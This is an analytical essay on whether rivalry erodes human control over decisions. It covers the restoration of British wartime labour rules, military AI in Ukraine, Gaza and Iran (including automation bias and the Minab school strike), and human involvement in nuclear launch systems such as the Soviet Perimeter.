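The unions had relaxed their rules in 1915 in exchange for a promise that they would be restored. Parliament kept the promise with the Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act, which became law on 15 August 1919, nine months after the armistice. Horne had found records of 30,000 to 40,000 departures from pre-war customs, and he thought the list was incomplete.

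Parliament passed a similar Act during the Second World War. The table compares the two.

| | 1919 Act | 1942 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What employers had to restore | Workshop rules and customs dropped because of the war | Trade practices dropped during the war |
| Deadline | Two months after the Act passed | Two months after an official end-of-war date, which the minister would choose |
| How long they had to keep them | One year | Eighteen months |
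| Enforcement | A complaint to a munitions tribunal, with a fine of £25 a day | Conciliation, then arbitration, then prosecution of an employer who defied the award |
| Permitted exceptions | An agreement with the union whose custom it was | The same |

The 1919 Act also required factories that had opened during the war to adopt the customs of comparable older ones, but it exempted industries that were new to Britain. If such a factory had honestly misunderstood its duty, the tribunal could explain the duty instead of imposing a fine, according to the text of the Act in Wolfe's *Labour supply and regulation*.

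Employers seem to have restored most of the rules. Rubin (1989), in *Law as a Bargaining Weapon*, cites the labour historian G. D. H. Cole's view that employers took the "line of least resistance" after years of union campaigning. A study of the Clyde valley, a centre of shipbuilding and engineering, counted only 25 complaints. Employers may have complied, but some workers may also have found the law too hard to use. One union official told a tribunal that his members couldn't follow the legal arguments. After a Scottish appeal judgment went against the unions, the ministry's top civil servant privately admitted that the ruling was "not in harmony" with the wartime promises.

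The government stood by the Act even when its effects were embarrassing. According to Hansard (1920), an MP complained in February 1920 that a tribunal had fined an employer for hiring disabled ex-servicemen at more than the union rate. Horne replied that he could not propose any amendment because the Act fulfilled a pledge.

Giving skilled men their jobs back often meant taking those jobs from women. One MP wanted the bill to say that no woman should be disqualified by her sex from work she could do, but the Speaker thought this would negate the whole bill (Hansard, 1919). J. R. Clynes, a Labour MP who supported the bill, pointed out that employers and the skilled unions had agreed on it without involving hundreds of thousands of workers who belonged to neither side.

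Britain restored the protections despite strong competitive pressure. Horne warned that the country had large foreign debts and growing American rivals in shipping, and that output was as vital as it had been during the war. He hoped the unions would not insist on customs that held it back. A history of the Weir engineering company, which Rubin cites, argues that employers in the west of Scotland returned to the old methods to avoid a fight with skilled engineers, and that this put their industry at a disadvantage against foreign firms. Other historians disagree, but if this account is right, it is evidence against the competition hypothesis.

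The legal duty lasted only a year. By 1922 unemployment was high and the unions had much less power to defend the customs themselves. That year employers locked engineers out for weeks or months. Rubin traces the background of the dispute partly to the conflicts over restoration. Ellis Smith, a union MP who had lived through the lockout, said in 1942 that workers "got few benefits from that Act" (Hansard, *Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices*, 1942).

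### The rules that unions left in cold storage

Dilution was widespread again in the Second World War. *Women Workers in Essential British Metal and Chemical Industries* (Hart and Roberts, 2023) reports that women's share of employment in those industries rose from 16 per cent in 1939 to 37 per cent in 1943. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, called the unions' customs "a real property right" and promised in the 1942 Act to restore them.

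The duty would begin only once a minister fixed an official end date for the war. The government first chose December 1947, according to Hansard (1946), then postponed the date to the end of 1948 and kept postponing it every year under emergency legislation. By November 1950, more than five years after the fighting stopped, it had still not fixed a date.

Parliament then passed another Act that removed the deadline. An opposition MP approvingly described this as putting restoration into "cold storage", according to Hansard (1950). Hansard also records Lord Altrincham telling the House of Lords that the bill's real purpose was "to validate the non-restoration" of the old practices. The duty apparently never took effect, and the *Statute Law (Repeals) Act 1986* (1986) repealed both the 1942 and 1950 Acts as part of a general tidying of old laws.

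Unlike in 1919, the unions agreed to this, and the Trades Union Congress supported each delay. Many of the newcomers had joined unions. Altrincham thought that fear of unemployment was the main reason for such practices, and in 1950 unemployment was low. Very few employers and unions had recorded the abandoned practices at the ministry's offices, so restoring them would have been difficult anyway.

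Ministers gave much the same economic reasons for postponing restoration after 1945 as Horne had given for raising output in 1919. Competition alone therefore can't explain why the rules returned after the First World War but not after the Second. The difference was that workers no longer insisted on the restoration they had been promised.

### The end of the American suspensions

American workers had no comparable promise. The Supreme Court's ruling prevented the train-length limit from returning for interstate trains, and President Truman's post-war order still allowed longer days on some public works.

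Employers nevertheless went back to much of their pre-war staffing. Rose found in *Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation During World War II* that returning veterans and cuts in war industries displaced many of the women who had taken wartime jobs, although these women were interested in staying. Employers didn't need a restoration law to remove them because they had little power to resist.

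### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew through a series of national crises. He calls this a ratchet effect because the government gives up only part of its new power when each crisis ends. Higgs later wrote that the rest becomes established in agencies, routine practices and, most importantly, people's ideas about what government should do.

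Britain in 1919 fits this only partly. According to the TUC, Parliament restored the unions' customs and abolished compulsory arbitration in the war industries. But it also created a permanent Industrial Court for voluntary arbitration, and a research board that lasted for decades replaced the committee on munition workers' health. The wartime munitions tribunals also continued for a while, but only to help undo the wartime changes.

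The years after 1945 look more like a ratchet, since the government used emergency legislation to keep a wartime arrangement going in peacetime, though the people who had given up their rights consented. Higgs's theory is about governments gaining power, but a government that suspends a staffing rule mostly gives employers more freedom. He also claims only that governments keep some of their emergency powers, so a case in which most of the old rules return doesn't refute him.

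### Why workers could obtain a promise

Clynes, a union delegate at the Treasury talks in 1915, said the unions demanded a promise of legislation because they didn't trust employers to restore the old conditions voluntarily. He credited patriotism for the unions' concessions, but the government also had a practical reason to offer something in return, because it needed skilled engineers even in diluted workshops, and they could strike.

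The government banned strikes in munitions work and stopped workers there from moving to another employer without their current employer's permission. It repealed the restriction on changing employers in October 1917. The government would hardly have needed such drastic measures if these workers had been easy to replace.

The unions still had this power in 1919 and could make trouble for employers who broke the promise. The government may also have expected to need their cooperation again. Bevin presented his 1942 bill as following the 1919 precedent, and Smith's bitterness about the 1922 lockout shows how long workers remembered events after the previous war.

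### When the suspension removes the workers

The wartime cases suggest, although none of them tests it, that automation could weaken workers' power to make a government restore a suspended protection. Suppose a government suspends border officers' check on watchlist matches for ninety days and promises their union that it will bring the check back. When the suspension begins, the officers can threaten to stop work and close the airport. After the barriers have run without them for ninety days, the officers can no longer close the airport by refusing to work until the check is restored.

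The skilled turner kept his bargaining power because the factory still needed him to set up the machines. The suspension takes away the officers' bargaining power just when they need it to enforce the promise. If it lasts for years, the agency may also dismiss them or let them get out of practice. Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work.

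One objection is that dilution also relied on new machinery, yet the unions got their rules back. An automated border would still need technicians, who could strike in support of the officers, though they would have less reason to than the officers. Courts, voters and legislators could also enforce the promise without workers' help. A statute could set a date for restoring the check and a daily fine for missing it, as the 1919 Act did. But unions enforced that Act by noticing breaches in their own workshops. Travellers can't do that, so a regulator would have to inspect the system.

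Workers may not want the rule back even when they have the power to demand it, as the unions showed after 1945. The officers' union might give up the check in exchange for higher pay. The check exists mainly to protect travellers, who would have no part in those negotiations, much like the women who lost their jobs in 1919.

A government that intended to restore the check could keep some officers examining a sample of matches throughout the suspension. It would then still have trained staff and know how often the software was wrong. But it would have to keep paying those officers, which a government that had suspended the check to save money or staff might be unwilling to do.

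## What does a military gain and lose by removing human decisions?

Wage records from British munitions factories showed how little a seventieth hour of work added to a week's output. No army publishes comparable records of what it gains by taking a person out of a decision to attack, but the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran give some idea.

By removing human decisions, a military can react faster than a person could, keep using a drone after the enemy has jammed its radio link, or handle more weapons and targets than its staff could manage. How much it gains over its rivals also depends on which human task it drops. Choosing a target, steering a weapon towards it and calling off the attack are separate jobs, and a military can automate one without the others.

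### Seconds to stop a missile

Suppose a ship's radar detects twelve missiles 24 kilometres away, each flying toward the ship at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 80 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to examine and approve each shot can approve eight in that time, so the ship cannot fire at the other four. In practice it would stop fewer than eight, because its interceptors also need time to reach their targets.

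Navies have dealt with this by moving the human decision earlier. The commander of a warship with the American Aegis air-defence system chooses in advance among sets of rules that give the system more or less freedom against different threats, according to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay by Michael Carey of the American Society for AI. Carey thinks this suits warships because they move slowly and mostly defend themselves. An attack drone might pass over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field in one flight, and the same settings may not be right for all three.

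Speed is a weaker argument for automating attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). That speed is much more useful against a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes than against a building.

### What a jammed drone gains

The most widely quoted figures on jamming come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Most of the drones it describes are small and cheap, and pilots fly them using video from an onboard camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose control of the drone during the final approach.

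Automatic guidance takes over before that point. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. A small computer on the drone then tracks the truck and steers towards it. The drone can lock on from about a kilometre away, well outside the jammer's reach. One Ukrainian company's module costs $50 to $100.

The study puts the share of drones that hit their targets at 10 to 20 per cent without automatic guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Bondar interviewed people in the Ukrainian armed forces and defence companies, and several of them agreed that the figures were correct. However, the figures don't come from a controlled trial, and some of the companies sell the equipment.

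The figures are consistent with each other. At a 15 per cent success rate, an army needs about seven drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs between one and two. The study reports that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. But both sets of figures may reflect the same people's impressions, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

The improvement depends heavily on the pilot's skill. According to the same study, highly skilled operators hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help. Kirichenko (2025) uses this higher baseline and reports a rise to around 80 per cent. Automatic guidance therefore roughly doubles a good pilot's hit rate, but it may multiply an ordinary pilot's by five. An army short of good pilots benefits most, especially since soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in less than a day.

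The operator confirms the target before the drone locks on, so the improvement in these figures comes from automating the steering. The figures are good evidence that requiring human control up to the moment of impact carries a large penalty. They don't measure the penalty for requiring a person to pick the target, because none of them compares drones whose targets a person chose with drones that chose their own.

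The army loses the ability to call off an attack after launch. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 50 seconds to cover the last kilometre to a target such as a truck. If a family walks up to the truck during that time and the enemy is jamming the drone's control link, the pilot can't stop the attack.

Automatic guidance was still rare when Bondar did her research. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). By August 2026 Carey was calling the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead". But he describes a less drastic change, in which the human contribution often ends when the drone locks on. He adds that an enemy can't jam a drone controlled through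 a fibre-optic cable, so an army can sometimes avoid jamming without removing the pilot.

### Drones that pick their own targets

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. It also reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Ten drones flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The test was a one-off, but Ukraine has since tested other systems that select their own targets in Crimea, a former defence minister said in July 2026.

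Russia seems to have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators think the drone chose its own final target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six was transmitting. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, with code showing which objects the drones had been trained to attack.

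An operator is thought to have programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would look for something like a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded without hitting either. Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising such a case, but Times reporters saw computers in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The person who chose a petrol station had already put civilians in danger, but once the drone was in the air, nobody could correct its course or stop it.

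These are still exceptions. According to Meduza, until the summer of 2026 the two sides used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. McAuliffe wrote in September that a fully autonomous battlefield had not yet arrived but was plausible within a few years (*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, 2026).

People have mostly kept the choice of target through more than four years of a war in which Ukraine is fighting for survival. This is only weak evidence against the competition hypothesis. Immature technology is the main reason for the lack of full autonomy, according to the CSIS study, and an army gives up little by leaving a decision to humans when its machines can't yet make it well.

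### Thousands of targets

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that air forces rarely announced hitting more than 250 targets in a day before October 2023. The table combines Airwars' figures with a later US total for Iran from Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

| Campaign | Targets the attacker announced | Period | Average per day |
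|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | Just over 3,000 | First six months | About 17 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | More than 1,000 | 52 days | About 19 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 | First 23 days | About 478 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | More than 2,000 | First four days | About 500 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | More than 13,000 | 28 February to 9 April | About 320 |

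Israel was also bombing Iran, and Airwars estimates that the two bombing campaigns together hit about 1,000 targets a day at first. Armed forces can count targets differently, so the comparison is rough.

AI helped Israel find more targets to bomb in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that the air force used to run out of worthwhile targets when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora ("the Gospel") let it identify new ones much faster.

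The role of AI in Iran is harder to establish. American forces used Palantir's Maven system, but Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes its exact use as unclear. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Factors other than AI must explain some of the pace of the strikes. Defense One (2026) explains that intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places not to strike, such as schools. Other staff then match targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander. A list compiled in peacetime could have supplied many of the 1,000 targets that American forces hit on the first day.

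### How long does a person look?

In 2024 +972 published an investigation of Lavender, another Israeli system, which marked individuals in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Others said the main check was whether the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems are tools that help analysts, who must examine each target independently.

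The officers were anonymous, and the military has not released records that would settle the matter. But the two accounts don't fully contradict each other, because the rules could require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it.

American commanders also say that people remain in charge, and Cooper said a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* is more sceptical. It says officers "supposedly" review every target and have less and less time to do so.

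One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 500 targets in under three hours. If each target needed two hours of checking, the same list would take 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for each of 125 analysts. Cooper's statement would be true in both cases. A rule that a human must make the final decision can therefore stay in force while the review of each target shrinks from two hours to 20 seconds.

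This also gives a rough estimate of the penalty. A large military could find 125 analysts, but they would be expensive and it would have to train them before the war starts. Human review of planned attacks is expensive because there are so many to review, whereas in missile defence the problem is a delay of ten seconds, which adding officers would not shorten.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

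More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to question the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event that the instruments showed, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it wrongly prompted them to act, about 65 per cent did so, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

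The simulator results may not apply to officers choosing targets, because the participants were students whose mistakes couldn't kill anyone. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn later ran a larger experiment on a military task, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, though this levelled off among people who knew the most. The result suggests that a short course on a new targeting system could make officers trust it more without improving their judgment.

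Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, but where people were better, the combination did better than either alone.

This supports removing the reviewer from tasks that machines do reliably better, such as predicting a missile's path, but not from judging whether a building is still a barracks, unless somebody has shown that the software is better at that too. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy can still be worth keeping if they prevent a few disastrous errors.

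### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials described its findings to American reporters. The military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that didn't connect to the main military intelligence database. These details come from *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of the American reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

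Some staff at Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. So these staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir didn't think the software was doing.

Erfan blames AI in his headline, but his article also lists old intelligence, staffing cuts and a weakened office for protecting civilians. A person may well have approved the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, the military complied with a rule requiring human approval and still hit a school, because the person who approved the target didn't find out that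 it had become one.

The school wasn't going to move, and no incoming missile forced a decision within seconds, so checking a recent photograph would have taken the military very little effort. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to check intelligence. Software could be good at flagging that a picture is eight years old. But someone still has to be responsible for acting on the warning, and officers might start treating the lack of a warning as proof that a target is valid.

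### Friendly fire

Automated air defences can also kill a military's own personnel and allies. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification signal had not worked. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

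The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot batteries had operated largely automatically and that the military had trained crews to trust the software. Automatic operation would have made sense under a heavy missile attack, but allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the campaign, while the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. With that many flights, a system that wrongly fires at one friendly flight in 10,000 would attack about four friendly aircraft, nearly half the number of missiles engaged.

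People can make the same mistake without automatic firing. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. They thought it was descending towards them, although their equipment showed it climbing. Requiring an officer's approval therefore offers little protection if the officer is frightened, has only a minute and doesn't check the instruments.

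### Escalation and loss of control

If two rival forces both fire automatically, one error can trigger others. Suppose an uncrewed boat's software misidentifies a flare as a missile and the boat fires at a ship. The ship's automatic guns destroy the boat, and shore batteries on the boat's side respond to what is now a real attack, with every machine following its instructions. By the time an officer reads the first report, people on both sides may be dead, and both governments will find it hard to back down. Stanislav Petrov could prevent something similar in 1983 because he had a few minutes to doubt his computer's warning.

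There is little direct evidence of how likely this is. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame with autonomous forces and concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that the forces' speed led to unintended escalation. A wargame's outcome depends on its players' choices and its designers' rules, so it can show that such a spiral is plausible but not how often it would happen.

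A commander can also lose control without escalation, because the situation changes after launch. Software can misinterpret what it detects. The CSIS study describes a Ukrainian system that recognises infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but recognising a minivan doesn't reveal who is inside. Both armies use inflatable tanks and other decoys. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that soldiers disguise themselves as civilians to escape drones, which makes real civilians look more suspicious.

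Carey proposes to preserve control by having commanders set limits on a map before launch. They would divide the battlefield into cells, decide how much autonomy to allow in each, and set a time limit. A drone might attack tanks freely in an empty valley but need a person's approval near a hospital. It would carry the map on board, so it could obey the limits without a radio link. If it crossed a boundary or ran out of time, it would switch to its most restrictive mode. Investigators would know who had authorised what.

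This would give a commander more influence than approving a blurred image in three seconds. But the map has to be right, and the database behind the Minab strike listed a school as a military site. A commander who relied on that database could authorise a whole swarm to attack the area, with no pilot who might see the football pitch and refuse. Carey acknowledges that getting the map right, and keeping it right, is "the real work". He would also welcome maps drafted by AI once it is better than people at drafting them, but officers could then end up rubber-stamping the maps instead of the targets.

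### Which human decisions are expensive to keep?

| Task | Penalty for keeping a person | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each shot against a missile salvo | Very large | There may be only seconds, and more officers don't help |
| Choosing a ship's defensive settings beforehand | Small | The commander can decide before the attack |
| Steering a drone through jamming | Large | The pilot loses the link, unless the drone uses a cable |
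| Choosing a drone's target before it locks on | Small while the link works, larger once jamming reaches the search area | The operator can usually still see the target |
| Checking a fixed target on a prepared list | Small per target | The building won't move, but the army must pay analysts |

Ukraine's long-range attacks give the last row some support. One drone, the Lyutyi, reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries by early 2025. According to the CSIS study, an operator received a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, and people still flew much of the final approach by hand. Jamming made manual flying difficult, but relying on people evidently didn't stop Ukraine from hitting refineries more than a thousand kilometres away.

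Keeping people in the decision therefore puts a military at the greatest disadvantage in missile defence, where most targets are objects, and the Pentagon's directive already exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review. The disadvantage is small in planned attacks on buildings, where a mistake can kill a hundred children. If armies responded only to competition, they would automate missile defence and keep careful reviewers for planned attacks. But the reports from Gaza and Minab suggest that review can become superficial even when a military has time for it, because checking targets takes staff and an officer who trusts the software sees little reason to look again.

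## Which human-involvement rules have lasted between armed rivals?

Nuclear launch is the most likely counterexample to the competition hypothesis. American and Russian missiles can reach the other country in about half an hour, so both countries have good reason to save every minute. Yet as far as outsiders can tell, both have left launch decisions to people for more than sixty years.

### Keys, codes and briefcases

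Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each member of a pair must be able to recognise when the other does something wrong. In a missile bunker, two officers must turn their switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Warheads can also have coded locks that prevent detonation until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s.

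Governments adopted these measures mainly to stop people such as thieves, allies or rogue officers from using the weapons without authorization. They also prevent a faulty computer from firing a missile by itself. But they don't require several people to judge whether launching is wise. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the crews check only that the order is authentic.

Russia spreads nuclear launch authority a little more widely. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that can send a permission code, and a launch needs codes from at least two of the three, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019).

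The codes may restrain the generals less than this suggests. Blair (1993) reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the military in both countries held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, so neither president could physically block one. If that is still true, the rule that a political leader must make the decision depends on military discipline.

### Promises to keep AI out of the decision

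In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). Dawn reported that China's official summary also included the point about human control, although nuclear arms talks between the two governments had stalled.

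The statement cost neither side anything, since both already claimed to work this way. It didn't define human control or provide for inspections.

A month later, the American defence act for fiscal 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The policy has no penalty for violations, but it became more important in June 2026, when President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 probably rescinded Biden's separate ban on removing people from these decisions.

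The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had sought since 2023. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association.

The omission could matter a great deal because software could choose the targets, estimate the deaths and rank three options for a president who has ten minutes to pick one. The president would still decide whether to launch, which would satisfy the ban, but the software would have made most of the choices behind that decision.

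Russia has already automated much of an even earlier step, the warning that an attack is under way. The warning system's designers originally planned to give operators a visual channel for assessing what the satellites detected, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified people had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be upset. According to Ryabikhin, the system now sets the threat level automatically. An operator who doubts the computer, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, can argue that the warning is a mistake and should go no further, but the computer issues it without the operator's agreement.

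### What did Perimeter automate?

The Soviet Union came closest to letting a machine launch by itself. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the 1970s engineers began work on a back-up system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. Blair learned how it worked from Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details:

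1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the unlock codes. The station can now act without further orders.
2. Equipment there registers whether contact with the General Staff has broken off and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If so, it forms a launch order, complete with codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
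4. Rockets at those sites record the order, launch themselves and spend about 30 minutes broadcasting it over the missile fields.
5. The nuclear missiles fire without any action by their own crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked what looked like a routine test of two Soviet missiles, launched 40 minutes apart. The first was in fact a communications rocket, which sent the launch order to the second, a long-range missile.

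On this account, the system could do nothing until the General Staff switched it on. Sources disagree on whether the final step also required a human decision. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was fully automated. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers holding "the fate of humanity in their hands". The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on interviews with a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, also concluded that officers in a bunker would have made the last decision, and that the Soviet leadership had considered and rejected a fully automatic version.

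The missile engineer Viktor Surikov similarly told an American interviewer in 1993 that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on a general's advice, and it "was never realized". But Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, described the Dead Hand to the same researchers as a real trigger for the communications rockets, according to the blogger Rijmenants (2010).

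I find Surikov more convincing because he was describing the rejection of his own design and had no obvious reason to make it up, but he might not have known what other engineers built later. The 1984 test showed that a rocket could pass on a launch order, but not whether a person had to approve the order first.

We can be confident that Perimeter existed and that its rockets could bypass missile crews. Someone probably had to take part after the attack. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system was still on duty. Its current capabilities are unknown outside Russia, and Ryabikhin treats reports that it now runs on AI as unconfirmed.

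The United States faced the same problem. According to Blair, its solution from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s was to give military commanders advance authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This left the decision to a human, but not an elected one. Fear of a rival therefore put pressure on both countries' rules, but it didn't force either to hand the decision to a machine.

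Perimeter may even have protected human judgment in deciding whether to launch on a warning. Surikov said that Soviet planning favoured striking first because well-informed leaders doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and still respond. A leader who trusts the back-up has less reason to launch on a warning that might be false, and can wait for proof. This benefit is plausible, but there is no record of a Soviet leader reasoning this way in a crisis.

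### Did agreement or fear keep people in charge?

No treaty required the two-person rule or coded locks, which predate the Biden–Xi statement by about sixty years. Each state adopted its own controls without inspecting the other's. Fear of losing control of one's own weapons explains these controls much better than agreement between rivals does.

It also fits the private-risk condition from the air-defence example. A country that launched by mistake could be destroyed as a result, and automation would usually gain it little. American missile submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so the president doesn't need to save three minutes to be able to retaliate.

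The gain is larger for states whose weapons or leaders an enemy could destroy quickly, and these are the states that have considered giving up human control. The Soviet Union is one example. Another is North Korea, whose 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an "automatic and immediate" strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer with advance orders would launch it.

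Human control can also weaken deterrence. During a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when his staff asked him to push a button, and he asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). A military planner could see that hesitation as a reason to automate the decision, though most people would be glad of it.

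Human involvement in nuclear launch decisions is good evidence against the claim that rivalry always removes people from decisions. But it doesn't refute the competition hypothesis, because the rule requiring it seems most secure where a state would gain little by dropping it.

### Blinding lasers and poison gas

Rivals have sometimes accepted limits on weapons even when they weren't afraid of losing control of them. In 1995 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms, agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had yet deployed them widely. The ban has largely held, although the United States had been developing such lasers and a Chinese company had offered one for sale.

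Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the ban doesn't cover accidental blindness from these uses. Rifles and shells could also do most of what a blinding laser could. The case is therefore weak evidence that rivals would keep an officer in the approval chain when this could lose them a battle, because it shows only that they can agree to ban a weapon they find repulsive and don't much need.

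Poison gas is a harder case for the competition hypothesis because it had real military uses. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use in war but not its possession, and several countries reserved the right to retaliate. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all had large stocks, and Germany had nerve agents that its enemies lacked. None of the four used gas on a significant scale against the others' armies or cities in Europe, although Germany murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers.

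The treaty alone can't explain this restraint, because Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China. Neither victim could retaliate with gas. Germany, by contrast, could expect British and American bombers to drop gas on its cities in return. Its armies also relied heavily on horses, which were difficult to protect. Other factors helped, such as many officers' dislike of a weapon that slowed their own troops.

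The gas case resembles the repeated version of the air-defence game, in which each side keeps a rule because the other can retaliate. But soldiers know when someone has gassed them, whereas they may not know whether the drone that hit their truck had an operator.

### Inspecting a rule that exists in software

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, identifies conditions that favor arms control, based on a long history of attempts to limit weapons. States are more likely to want a limit if the weapon seems horrible and has little military value. They are more likely to achieve one if the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, they can check compliance, and only a few countries have to take part.

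The table applies these conditions and the private-risk condition to the cases above. The ratings are rough judgments.

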